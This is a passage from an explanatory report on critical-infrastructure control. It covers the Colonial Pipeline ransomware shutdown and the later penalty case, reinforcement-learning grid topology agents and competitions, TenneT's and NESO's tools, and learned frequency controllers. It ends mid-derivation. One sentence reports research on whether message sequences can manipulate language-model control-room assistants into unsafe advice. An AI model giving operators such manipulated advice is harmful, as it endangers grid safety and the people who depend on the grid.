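An advisory program might have helped a great deal in Ohio, since most of the data it needed were correct and available. It would have had to run on machines other than FirstEnergy's two servers, or it would have stopped with them at 14:54. The operators would also have had to believe it, though they had already discounted AEP's reports because their own screens looked normal. Even then, they would have needed to send people out to open many of the switches by hand.

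## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021

On 7 May 2021 the operators of the Colonial Pipeline shut it down because they had no quick way to find out whether their control software was working properly. It probably was, so their problem was roughly the opposite of the one in Ohio, where operators kept trusting software that had failed. After the shutdown, filling stations across the eastern United States ran out of fuel.

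Colonial carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New Jersey. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the shutdown a month later at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). More details come from a penalty case that the federal pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), later brought against the company.

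### From shutdown to restart

Early on 7 May, Colonial discovered that criminals had encrypted files on its business computers, which handled records and finance, and were demanding a ransom for the key. Separate control systems, including SCADA, ran the pumps and valves, and Colonial could not tell whether the attack had reached them. The control room supervisor ordered a shutdown that morning, and the company stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline and took SCADA offline for the first time. Hurricanes had stopped parts of the pipeline before, but according to Blount the whole pipeline had been down only once, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date.

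Colonial also had to consider that someone might have attacked the pipe itself. Its staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route, over five times the pipeline's length, and found no damage. They kept the stopped line under pressure so that it could restart sooner. Because SCADA was offline, they checked the pressure by reading gauges in the field.

Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on 8 May, before it knew how much of its network the attack had affected. The decryption key it received worked only imperfectly. The company had good backups, but its security consultants, Mandiant, needed days to go through them. Colonial began running some segments by hand on 9 May and restarted the whole pipeline on 12 May. The pipeline would normally have carried more than 500 million gallons during the time it was down.

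By the time of the hearing, Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had entered the control systems. Colonial was only bringing seven finance systems back that week, so it had run the pipeline for nearly four weeks without them.

### The rule on running a pipeline by hand

US safety rules require the operator of a hazardous liquid pipeline to test and verify, at least once a year, an internal communication plan adequate for running the pipeline manually. The rule is about communication because a valve that closes too soon at one station can send a pressure surge to the next within a minute or so. A controller using SCADA can see both stations at once. Without SCADA, the people at the two stations have to agree on the order of their actions before anyone acts.

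In May 2022 PHMSA proposed penalties of $986,400 against Colonial for several alleged violations. Most of that sum, $846,300, was for Colonial's alleged failure to test and verify a communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. In its plan, Colonial cited the complexity of its system as a reason for having no specific plan for manual operation.

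PHMSA argued that the company had therefore improvised its approach to a manual restart. The agency said this could have put the pipe at greater risk and caused further delay, and that it made the fuel shortage and its effects on the public worse. Colonial denied worsening the disruption.

The law firm Vinson & Elkins criticised the case in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. It points out that the rule requires a communication plan, not the ability to run an entire pipeline without SCADA, which may not be feasible. The federal safety rules for liquid pipelines mention manual operation only once. This reading is fair, and it exposes a weakness in the rule, because a company could have a well-tested communication plan and still be unable to move much fuel.

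The firm's other objections are less convincing. Vinson & Elkins argues that PHMSA overlooked the safety benefit of not operating a pipeline while an intruder might control its SCADA system. But manual operation can move fuel without SCADA, so the danger of a hijacked system is a reason to prepare for manual operation. The firm also warns that the penalty complicates a company's decision to shut down as a precaution. But companies must test a plan every year, whether or not they are attacked, and a company that can run part of its pipeline by hand has less to lose by shutting down. The warning is partly valid only because PHMSA tied its complaint to the fuel shortage, so another company might conclude that regulators will blame it for the consequences of a cautious decision.

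The two sides settled in 2023 for $948,400, a reduction of less than 4 per cent. The settlement includes an acknowledgement that the attack did not cause the alleged violation, which is easy to accept because any failure to test a plan would have come before the attack. The acknowledgement does not resolve PHMSA's more important claim that the lack of a tested plan had made the effects of the attack worse.

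### Would a tested plan have shortened the shutdown?

Senator Josh Hawley asked Blount whether Colonial could run the pipeline manually in a future attack. Blount replied that the company had run small portions manually to relieve the shortage, and that its operations team had discussed running the whole system that way. The team had concluded that repairing the critical business systems would be quicker.

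Blount's answer is the best evidence for Colonial's side, but according to PHMSA, the company had never tested manual operation. His answer therefore doesn't show how long a restart would have taken with trained crews and a rehearsed plan. Colonial took two days to get the first segments moving by hand, and it probably spent some of that time working out arrangements it could have planned in advance.

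A tested plan would probably have restored some deliveries sooner, but it seems much less likely that it would have kept most of the fuel flowing. Blount's wording suggests that Colonial needed some of the damaged business systems even to operate manually, though he did not say which. The operator of a pipeline that carries many customers' fuel in batches has to know whose fuel is where, for example, and a list of telephone numbers cannot replace those records. Blount also said that many of the people who used to run such pipelines by hand had retired or were about to, and that the company had relied on the last of that generation in May 2021.

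### Why this was not a system accident

The company chose to stop the pipeline under uncertainty. No surge travelled from station to station, no pump overloaded the next one, and the attack led to no release of fuel. Perrow's categories do not fit deliberate attacks very well, but the sequence was closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident because each step followed predictably from the one before. The company lost confidence in one set of computers, stopped the equipment that might depend on them, and customers ran short.

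Vinson & Elkins say that Colonial shut down the pipeline to keep the hackers from sensitive data. Blount's explanation that the company feared for its control systems makes more sense, because stopping the pumps does not protect files. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that even a 1 per cent chance of an intruder in those systems would have justified the shutdown.

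A simple inequality shows what that claim implies. Let p be the probability that an intruder can operate the pipeline, L the harm to expect if the company keeps running it in that case, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p·L > C

With p at 0.01, L has to be more than 100 times C to justify stopping. That is plausible for the first few hours, when stored fuel keeps the cost of stopping low and a ruptured pipeline could kill people and stay shut for weeks. It becomes less plausible each day, because the cost of another day rises as tanks empty, while p should fall as investigators search the control systems and find nothing. Blount's remark is a good defence of the decision on the first morning, but it does not by itself justify waiting until 12 May. By then the decision depended on how quickly Colonial could confirm that its computers were safe to use, and on how much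 fuel it could move without them.

The control room supervisor could make the first decision alone because Colonial gave its staff authority to stop work when they saw a threat. This avoids part of Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Stopping a liquid pipeline is nearly always safe if operators do it in the right order, so a company can leave the decision to whoever is on duty. FirstEnergy's operators also had the authority to act in 2003, but they would have needed to know how many customers to disconnect and where, and doing so would have blacked out part of Cleveland.

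### Tight links and remaining slack

The tightest link in this case was between the business computers and the pipeline. As far as Mandiant could establish, the attackers never crossed it, but Colonial stopped the pumps within hours because it could not rule out a crossing. In Perrow's terms, the company had interconnected subsystems but needed segregated ones, along with a fast way to prove that they were segregated. Colonial later hired another security firm, Dragos, partly to improve the separation.

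The second tight link was the dependence on SCADA. Colonial could hold a stationary pipeline at a safe pressure with people and gauges, but it could not quickly run 5,500 miles of moving fuel that way. Blount called the pipeline one of the most complex pieces of energy infrastructure in America, and Colonial's plan had similarly cited complexity to explain its lack of specific manual procedures. Perrow meant something slightly different by "complex", since a pipeline can have many stations, branches and customers while its parts still affect one another in predictable ways. But if only software can keep track of all those parts, losing it leaves operators with the limited understanding and indirect information that Perrow associated with complex systems.

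The supply of fuel to customers was looser, and several kinds of slack delayed or reduced the shortage.

| Source of slack | How it helped | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in tanks | Terminals and filling stations could keep selling | Panic buying drained the stations |
| Road tankers | Regulators let drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads | At about 9,000 gallons a load, replacing the pipeline would take some 11,000 loads a day |
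| Manual operation | Moved some fuel from 9 May | Covered only small portions of the pipeline |
| Keeping the line under pressure | Made the restart quicker | Delivered nothing while the pumps were off |

Panic buying made the supply more tightly coupled than the size of the tanks would suggest. If 25 million drivers each put an extra 5 gallons in their cars, they take 125 million gallons out of filling stations, which is more than the pipeline carries in a day. That fuel is then unavailable to an ambulance or to a driver who has run out. Hawley said nearly 16,000 stations had no fuel. Blount described people fighting in queues and filling rubbish bags with petrol, and said he had worried about emergency services from the first day. He also wondered how a longer stoppage would have affected the airports that Colonial supplies.

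All this took days, whereas the Spanish grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Because fuel can be stored in tanks, Colonial had time to inspect the pipe, hire experts, negotiate with criminals and arrange for more lorries.

### Operating without trusted software

Learned controllers for pumps and compressors would be among the systems that Colonial had to take offline. An operator who installs one needs to be able to keep running without it when people suspect a problem with it, which may be long before anyone can confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, called Colonial one of hundreds of victims of ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure in 2021.

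The operator must first be able to stop the pipeline safely. Control rooms normally do this through the same systems that may be unreliable, so relief valves and pump shut-offs must work without them. Staff then need readings that bypass the suspect software, such as those Colonial's staff took from gauges in the field. How much service they can restore depends on whether they can run the equipment by hand or with simpler automatic controls, and whether they have practised doing so. Colonial stopped safely and obtained independent readings, but restored only a little service this way.

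A grid operator could not shut down as Colonial did, because a shutdown is the accident that operators are trying to prevent. If a learned controller became suspect, another form of control would have to take over while the grid kept running. Staff might have minutes to make the change for dispatch, but they would have only seconds for frequency regulation, so the replacement there would have to be automatic and already connected.

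Learned software could also make the doubt harder to resolve. If a company worries that an intruder has changed its software, as with ransomware, it can restore a clean copy and check that nobody has altered it. This works for a learned controller too. But if engineers suspect that the controller learned a bad rule in training, or that the pipeline has entered a state unlike anything in its training data, a clean copy will have the same fault. They would need to test how the controller behaves, which could take longer than checking backups, and run the pipeline without it in the meantime.

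## Learned controllers for dispatch and congestion

Dispatch leaves a person time to check what software proposes. One of its costly problems is congestion, which conventional software only partly solves. The cheapest schedule often requires a line to carry more power than it safely can, and operators then have to change where the power comes from or the route it takes. Researchers have trained controllers to do both in simulators. Grid operators have been more cautious, and most of their tools for this job rely on conventional optimisation.

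### How a learned agent relieves an overloaded line

Suppose two power plants each send 100 MW over separate lines to the same substation. Two more lines, A and B, run from the substation to a city, and each can carry 120 MW. Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their impedance. If A has half the impedance of B, it carries two-thirds of the total, or 133 MW, while B carries 67 MW. Line A is then at 111 per cent of its limit, although the two lines together have 40 MW to spare.

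An operator could use redispatch, cutting the two plants' output by 20 MW and raising output closer to the city by the same amount. This costs money because the replacement power is usually more expensive. Topology control costs almost nothing. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines, plants and customers connect, and a switch that joins them. If the operator opens that switch so that one plant feeds only line A and the other feeds only line B, each line carries 100 MW, or 83 per cent of its limit. But the lines can then no longer substitute for each other. If line A fails, its plant is cut off from the city, whereas before the change some of A's power could have moved to line B.

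Reinforcement learning trains a controller, which researchers call an agent, to make such choices by trial and error. Much of this work uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from the French grid operator RTE that advances in steps of five minutes. A survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, covers 26 designs. A typical one works as follows:

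1. The agent receives the state of the grid. This includes the output of each plant, the demand at each substation, the load on each line as a fraction of its limit, and the busbar to which everything connects.
2. If every line is below a threshold, often 95 per cent of its limit, the agent does nothing.
3. Otherwise, a neural network gives a probability to each action on a list. An action might move connections between busbars at one substation or switch a line in or out. Some agents can also change a plant's output or charge a battery.
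4. In many designs, the simulator then calculates the power flows that each of the most probable actions would produce, and the agent takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.
5. The simulator applies the action, moves on five minutes with new demand and weather, and returns a reward.

The power-flow check in step 4 catches actions that would relieve one line by overloading another. It usually covers only the next time step, so it misses actions that cause trouble an hour later. The agent has to learn about those from the reward.

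Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests built on Grid2Op, use a reward with three parts:

reward = a·(survival) + b·(spare line capacity) + c·(cost)

The agent receives a small reward for each step the grid keeps running. Spare capacity on the lines increases the reward, while redispatch costs and wasted energy reduce it. The weights a, b and c set the balance between these aims.

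A reward that simply added up the lines' spare capacity would not distinguish an overloaded grid from a safe one. In the example above, the lines have −13 MW and 53 MW to spare before the split and 20 MW each afterwards, and both pairs add up to 40 MW. The difference shows up later, because a line in these simulations disconnects once it has been overloaded for more than two steps. All 200 MW then moves to line B, which soon disconnects too, and the run ends.

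To connect an action with its later effects, many agents keep an estimate V of the total future reward they can expect from each state s. After moving to a new state s′ and receiving a reward r, the agent corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent estimates the value of the overloaded state at 50, tries the split, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state it estimates at 60. With γ at 0.99, the result is worth 1 + 59.4 = 60.4, which is 10.4 more than the original estimate. The agent raises that estimate and makes the split more probable in similar states, and it repeats this process over many thousands of steps. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in 11 of the 26 designs, limits how far each update can change the probabilities.

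The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count for the agent. If a γ of 0.99 applies at every five-minute step, a reward one day ahead counts for 5.5 per cent of an immediate one (0.99 to the power of 288), so the agent gains little by preparing this evening for tomorrow evening's peak.

### Why exhaustive search fails

If a substation has two busbars and n connected elements, each element can go on either busbar, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Half are duplicates, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Some of the rest leave plants or customers on a busbar with no line, which cuts them off. If m of the elements are plants, customers or batteries, the number of usable arrangements is

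2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

A substation with four lines, two plants and one customer has 64 − 7 = 57 arrangements. (Marchesini and colleagues give 55 because their formula subtracts the final 1 instead of adding it.) Each further element roughly doubles the number, and one large substation in their tests has more than 65,000 arrangements.

On a small grid, a program can still try every possible change. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, a program that simulated 133 possible changes on a 14-substation grid took about 0.37 seconds to choose one. A 36-substation grid in the same simulator has 66,810 possible changes to a single substation. At the same speed per change, checking them all would take about three minutes, still within a five-minute step.

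But a real operator also has to satisfy the N-1 rule. Testing every change against the loss of each of that grid's 59 lines would take about three hours. The best remedy may need two changes in a row, and testing all of the roughly 4.5 billion ordered pairs would take nearly five months, even without the N-1 tests. These are underestimates, since each calculation takes longer on a larger grid.

Conventional optimisation avoids some of this work by ruling out groups of options together, but it too struggles when the grid is large and the equations are nonlinear. Most designers of learned agents shorten the list of possible changes before training. For the larger simulated grids they often keep only 1 or 2 per cent, usually those that worked best on their own in earlier simulations. This can discard a change that is useful only in combination with another.

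### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to test whether reinforcement learning could handle these numbers. The organisers made the task harder almost every time.

| Competition | Simulated grid | New difficulty | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations | A month of operation using only topology changes | Two winners, one that relied on learning alone and one that simulated its best proposals before acting |
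| 2020, first | 36 substations | Planned maintenance and far more possible actions | A learned agent, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
| 2020, second | 36 and 118 substations | A program that disconnects lines; more renewable power | A learned network that drew up a shortlist for simulation |
| 2021 | 36 substations | Agents had to warn an operator before they failed | A learned network with rules and emergency redispatch |
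| 2022 | 118 substations | Less than 3 per cent fossil-fuelled generation | AlphaZero, which searches ahead through possible moves with the help of a learned network |
| 2023 | 118 substations | None; a repeat of 2022 | PPO for topology, conventional optimisation for redispatch |

In 2021 the second-placed team controlled the grid by simulating 208 actions and taking the best one, and used a neural network only to help decide when to raise an alarm. In 2022 neither the second- nor the third-placed entry used learning, although the second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning and found that it could not improve on their search. The competitions therefore provide much stronger evidence for using learning to narrow down the options than for using it to replace calculation.

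The 2021 competition came closest to the work of a control room. An agent gained points if it raised an alarm in good time before a failure and named the right part of the grid. The competition also limited the number of alarms each agent could raise, because constant warnings would be useless to an operator.

### How long learned agents keep a simulated grid running

After the competitions, van der Sar and colleagues compared common design choices on the 14-substation grid. The table below shows the average share of a 28-day run that each controller completed. The right-hand column covers runs in which a program kept disconnecting lines, and the learned agents had trained under the same conditions.

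| Controller | No forced disconnections | Forced disconnections |
|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Basic PPO agent | 87.3% | 5.7% |
| PPO agent with the best settings combined | 96.9% | 8.6% |
| Greedy search, which simulates every allowed change and takes the best | 100% | 9.0% |

The learned agents clearly acquired useful behaviour, but simple search still did better. The basic agent was faster, taking about 2 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 370 for greedy search. That difference hardly matters when the next step is five minutes away, but it would matter a great deal on a grid with tens of thousands of options, or if the software had to test every option against the N-1 rule.

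No controller completed a run with forced disconnections, and even greedy search lasted only about two and a half days on average. The test may be unreasonably hard. Another group found that this grid is almost impossible to operate when some lines are disabled, so the short runs are partly due to the grid rather than the controllers.

The experiments also show how hard it is to explain an agent's performance. An agent that received only the line loads survived 96 per cent of the time, while one that also received plant output and the grid's layout survived 87 per cent of the time. With different training settings, another set of inputs did best. Removing some of the supposed improvements from the combined agent made it slightly better. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that the improvements may interact in unexpected ways. This is a small example of the limited understanding on Perrow's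 list, and it arose on a grid of only 14 substations.

Learned controllers did much worse on larger grids when Marchesini and colleagues tested three standard algorithms on month-long runs. Each algorithm could choose from a list of 50 topology changes. On a grid with 14 substations, the best agent survived 99 per cent of the month, helped by a rule that left the grid alone while every line was below 95 per cent of its limit. Without the rule, the same algorithm survived 74 per cent. The best result was 29 per cent on 36 substations and 28 per cent on 118, or eight to nine days. Agents that could only change plant output did worse in most of these tests.

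These figures come from ordinary algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so better results may be possible, and specialised agents have made progress on the 118-substation grid. Van der Sar and colleagues report that one agent, which steers towards layouts known to be robust, raised average survival from about four days to five. They also report strong results from a 2025 agent that learns by imitating a search program and scores every option instead of copying only the best one. Newer research continues in both directions. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to the AlphaZero method, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) builds knowledge of physics into the learning.

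Marchesini and colleagues also tried to make an agent safer by giving it explicit limits on overloads and lost supply. On the 14-substation grid, it performed worse and overloaded lines more severely than agents without the limits. They suspect that the limits made the whole task harder to learn.

Even a perfect score in Grid2Op would leave open whether an agent could run a real grid safely. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of connection points, and the simulator replaces the full N-1 test with occasional disconnections. It also manages voltage and the balance between supply and demand for the agent. In Spain in 2025, operators reconnected lines to damp oscillations, which also raised the voltage. An agent trained only to relieve overloaded lines could make a similar change, and its training would not have discouraged it.

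### Forecasts, recommendations and direct action

How much a program can affect the grid depends on where its output goes. There are three main possibilities:

- **Forecast:** the program predicts demand, wind or sunshine, and a conventional dispatch program uses the prediction while applying its usual limits.
- **Ranked recommendation:** the program works in advisory mode and proposes actions in order of merit.
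- **Action without approval:** the program sends commands straight to the equipment.

The agents in the competitions acted without human approval, but only on simulated equipment. The tools that grid operators use mostly produce forecasts or recommendations.

A forecast has the least direct influence, but people supervise it less closely than a recommendation in that nobody needs to approve each predicted value before the dispatch program uses it. Operators hold reserve capacity because they expect forecasts to be wrong, and the dispatch program will not schedule flows that it calculates would overload a line, even when forecast demand is high. A recommendation limits operators mainly through what the software leaves out, since someone choosing among 20 good options may never learn that the software discarded a better one.

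### GridOptions in the Netherlands

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a recommendation tool, GridOptions, for topology control. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine controllable substations in a congested part of the 110 kV grid where developers want to connect many solar parks. The tool resembles the competition agents but uses conventional optimisation in several stages instead of machine learning.

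The program first calculates the load on every line for each permitted layout and each time step of the next day, with the grid intact and after the loss of single components. For speed, it uses DC load flow, an approximation that ignores reactive power and assumes voltages stay near normal. It then keeps layouts that remain safe for long periods, so operators don't have to switch back and forth.

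Next, the program searches for routes through the possible layouts over a day. Each point on a route is a layout at a particular time, and each step carries a penalty that depends on line loads and the amount of switching. The route with the lowest total penalty is a plan for the day. The program repeats the search with different weights on the penalties to produce plans that suit different priorities, then selects about 20 to 30 of them. Finally, TenneT's ordinary simulation software checks those plans with a full calculation that includes voltage and reactive power.

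Operators see GridOptions' results on a dashboard the evening before. They can compare how heavily each plan loads the lines and how much switching it requires, then inspect any hour in detail. GridOptions reads TenneT's grid models and forecasts but does not operate the switches, and a person makes the final choice.

Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. In one example, changing two substations in the morning removed the overloads for nearly the whole day. These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developers, who left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a separate article.

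The way TenneT deployed the tool may be more instructive than the savings. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to learn unfamiliar layouts each evening before they could use them safely. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist of plans. The software checks these against each day's forecast, while the slower search runs separately on past days. Staff discuss any new plans with the operators and update the list perhaps once a month.

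This arrangement gives up some flexibility in exchange for interactions that people can learn and foresee, which should keep the grid nearer the linear side of Perrow's chart. The loss of flexibility may be small. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, the learned agent with the best combined settings used only seven distinct actions on average when nothing forced lines out of service. If the same were true on real grids, engineers could train an agent, find the few actions it relies on, and teach those to the operators without connecting the agent to the grid. The evidence so far comes from a 14-substation simulation, and a larger grid or one under stress could need many more actions.

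### What the British operator found elsewhere

For *Network Topology Optimisation*, staff and consultants at Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) interviewed six software vendors and nine grid operators, and did desk research on others. They found that 13 grid operators had topology optimisation tools at least partly in operation. No single mathematical method dominates, and only a handful of operators are in the early stages of using machine learning. NESO doesn't rate the products by name, so its comparison doesn't show how good any particular tool is.

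In most cases a support team runs the tool during operational planning and passes its advice to the control room. NESO found that the tools are not integrated with operators' SCADA and energy management systems. It also reports that the best user interface has "automated execution" for 95 per cent of topology actions. Given the lack of integration, this probably means the software runs the calculations by itself but does not operate the switches.

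If such a tool is separate from live control, it can fail without disturbing the grid. But most vendors then have to build their own copy of the network model, and if the copy differs from the real grid, the tool's advice may be wrong. An outdated model disabled MISO's state estimator in 2003.

NESO also found that no tool yet deals with overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Most use the DC approximation and check the results afterwards. The approximation is typically within 1 or 2 per cent of a full calculation, but errors can reach about 25 per cent. On ordinary processors, a full calculation for a network the size of Britain's takes about 18 times as long. Learned models are attractive because, once trained, they can estimate the result of a full calculation very quickly. NESO also lists their drawbacks, including poor accuracy on unfamiliar data and fragility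 when the network changes.

European university studies estimate that topology optimisation could cut congestion costs by up to half, but NESO considers the required number of simultaneous switching actions impractical for a control room. It estimates that coordinating two or three actions could save a further 1 to 3 per cent of balancing costs. Britain's balancing costs were £2,506 million in 2023/24, so the saving would be about £25 million to £75 million a year. One North American tool has reportedly saved $100 million in congestion costs.

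NESO proposes to introduce a tool for overloads by March 2028 and to finish adding voltage, stability and full integration by 2036. On that timetable, any move from giving advice towards a closer connection with live control would be slow.

### Dispatch and forecasting at American utilities

Some American utilities have adopted machine learning for forecasts and scheduling. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that the energy company NextEra attributes $20 million in savings to dispatch optimisation. The tool is probably Optos Composer. According to Google Cloud, NextEra's technology partner, it helps operating teams make market decisions, which suggests that people still approve those decisions. The savings figure is NextEra's own, and without a comparison against an ordinary optimiser, it is unclear how much of the saving comes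 from machine learning.

In a statement also carried by the American Public Power Association, Tami Wilson, finance chief of the South Carolina state-owned utility Santee Cooper, said that a one-degree difference in temperature on the coldest winter day can cost up to $100,000 an hour on the spot market. Her figure is the cost of an error rather than an achieved saving. *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the utility was still planning to use the new tools. Google Cloud (2026) quotes an estimate that better forecasts could save millions of dollars a year. At $100,000 an hour, saving $1 million would require avoiding ten hours of one-degree error, so most of the benefit would have to come from smaller improvements on ordinary days.

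An error in such a forecast causes fairly predictable trouble. If the utility expects too much demand, it wastes fuel and runs plants it doesn't need. If it expects too little, it has to buy expensive power at short notice. On a very cold day there may not be enough to buy, but operators can see the shortage developing and already have procedures for it. In Perrow's terms, such an error is close to a component failure, and a better forecast should make it rarer.

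*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes more ambitious work funded by the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. The AI tools would manage grid operations, help operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, the analyses engineers carry out before a new plant or large customer joins the grid. These uses carry very different risks because engineers have months to find a mistake in an interconnection study, while an operator may have only minutes to question advice during an emergency.

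For now, utilities use AI for tasks such as setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand, according to Utility Dive's October newsletter *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026). The newsletter lists uneven results and the difficulty of auditing AI systems as obstacles to wider use. One expert told the publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did. This would seriously hamper an investigation after a blackout. Investigators could explain the 2003 and 2025 blackouts in detail largely because they could establish what each relay and program had done, and why.

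### Language-model assistants for control rooms

Some researchers want operators to be able to ask for advice in ordinary language. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes connecting a language model to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, to support decisions in the control room. Earlier prototypes include eGridGPT and GridMind. Most of this work is still at the research stage, and researchers generally present it as support for operators.

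*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) shows how designers can limit the risk of a fluent but wrong answer. They train a general language model further on descriptions of grid conditions and require it to answer with a list of actions in a fixed format, which ordinary grid software can read and test before anyone acts. The language model supplies candidate plans, much as the neural network does in the competition agents, and conventional calculations determine whether the plans are feasible.

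This check is valuable, but it covers only the proposed actions. A plan can pass every power-flow test and still be a poor choice because the model failed to find a cheaper one or received out-of-date grid data. The check also doesn't cover the assistant's descriptions of the grid to the operator. In Ohio in 2003, an assistant that summarised FirstEnergy's readings could have alerted the operators to the danger or given them another reason not to look at the readings themselves. Researchers have also begun to test whether a series of messages can manipulate such assistants into giving unsafe advice.

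## Learned controllers for frequency, voltage and emergencies

Operators usually have time to reject a bad dispatch recommendation, but the controls that hold frequency steady or disconnect customers to stop a collapse act too quickly for an operator to intervene. Researchers have trained neural networks for these jobs, and the networks have often outperformed conventional equipment in simulation, but there is much less evidence from real grids.

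### The conventional layers

The first response to a lost power plant is local. A governor, the device that sets how much steam or water enters a turbine, measures the frequency at its own plant and changes the output in proportion:

change in power = −k·(f − f0)

Engineers call this droop control. With a typical setting of 4 per cent, a plant would add its full rated power if the frequency fell by 4 per cent (2 Hz on a 50 Hz grid). A 100 MW battery with that setting adds 10 MW when the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz. Batteries and solar plants connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters. These can follow the droop rule faster than a turbine can, and they can also follow almost any other rule.

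Droop stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, because the extra power lasts only as long as the deviation does. Automatic generation control (AGC) then restores it. Every few seconds, a computer in the control room calculates an error for its own part of the grid:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β·(f − f0)

Here β is the number of megawatts that the area's own droop response should supply per hertz. Suppose a neighbouring area loses a plant and the frequency falls by 0.05 Hz. An area with a β of 2,000 MW per hertz exports an extra 100 MW, the two terms cancel, and AGC leaves the correction to the neighbour. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that AGC quite often suspends itself because of a bad measurement, and that staff then dispatch plants by hand. They can because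 governors keep responding in the meantime.

If these layers are not enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers once frequency or voltage has stayed below a threshold for a set time. Grids also have special protection schemes, which carry out a prearranged action after a particular failure. Engineers choose the settings in advance from a few typical or worst-case conditions. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as "set-and-forget".

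Researchers have proposed learned versions of every layer:

| Layer | Conventional rule | What the learned version does |
|---|---|---|
| Local frequency response | Changes power in proportion to the deviation | Replaces the straight line with a curve fitted in simulation |
| Central frequency signal | Divides the required correction among plants | Divides it among batteries so as to reduce wear |
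| Voltage control | Operators or fixed rules choose plant voltages | Chooses new settings every few minutes |
| Emergency load shedding | Each relay acts on the voltage at its own substation | Decides how much to shed at many substations together |
| Generator protection | A relay disconnects a machine that falls out of step | Adapts that decision to the state of the grid |

These proposals carry very different risks. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how batteries should share the work of following a regulation signal. It tests its method on mathematical models of that signal, one fitted to real records. A poor decision by this controller would mostly wear out batteries. *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection* uses a neural network for part of a relay's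 function and tests it in a standard 300-bus simulation (a bus is a connection point on the grid). A wrong decision by this network on a real grid could disconnect a healthy power plant.

### One frequency controller in full

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, designed a replacement for droop control in inverters. It works as follows:

1. The inverter measures ω, the difference between the local frequency and its normal value.
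2. A small neural network with 20 hidden units turns that single number into a command, u.
3. The controller limits u to what the inverter can deliver. A positive u means less power, so the inverter cuts back when the frequency is high and adds power when it is low.
4. The grid responds, and the inverter measures again.

Each inverter uses only its own measurement, so the design needs no communication network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the neural networks to minimise a cost, which is the negative of a reward. For each location:

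cost = largest |ω| + γ·(average of u²)

The first term penalises the worst frequency deviation and the second penalises control effort. Cui and colleagues set γ to 0.01. If one controller lets the frequency deviate by 0.10 with an average u² of 4, and another holds the deviation to 0.08 with an average u² of 9, their totals are 0.14 and 0.17. Training therefore favours the first controller, even though its frequency deviates further.

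The algorithm simulates two seconds of grid behaviour from 800 random starting states, calculates how a small change in each network weight would alter the training loss, and adjusts the weights. Repeating this 600 times took 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

Cui and colleagues tested the result on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. The average cost was about 11 per cent lower than with the best straight-line droop. After a sudden rise in demand, both controllers allowed a similar peak deviation, but the learned one used much less power. That saving is useful to whoever owns the batteries, but the improvement in the reliability of supply is modest.

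They also trained an ordinary neural network without restrictions on its shape. Its training loss settled at a reasonable level, giving no warning that the network would make the grid oscillate violently in later tests. Training can check only a limited number of cases, and an oscillation that takes more than two seconds to grow would add little to the loss.

### How a Lyapunov condition guarantees stability

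A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom because friction keeps draining its energy. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that acts like that energy. If engineers can prove that it falls whenever the system is away from its resting point, they know the system must settle, without having to simulate every possible disturbance.

Take a single machine with inertia M and natural damping D, on a grid where supply and demand otherwise match:

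M·dω/dt = −D·ω − u(ω)

Let V = ½·M·ω², which is zero only when the frequency is normal. Its rate of change is

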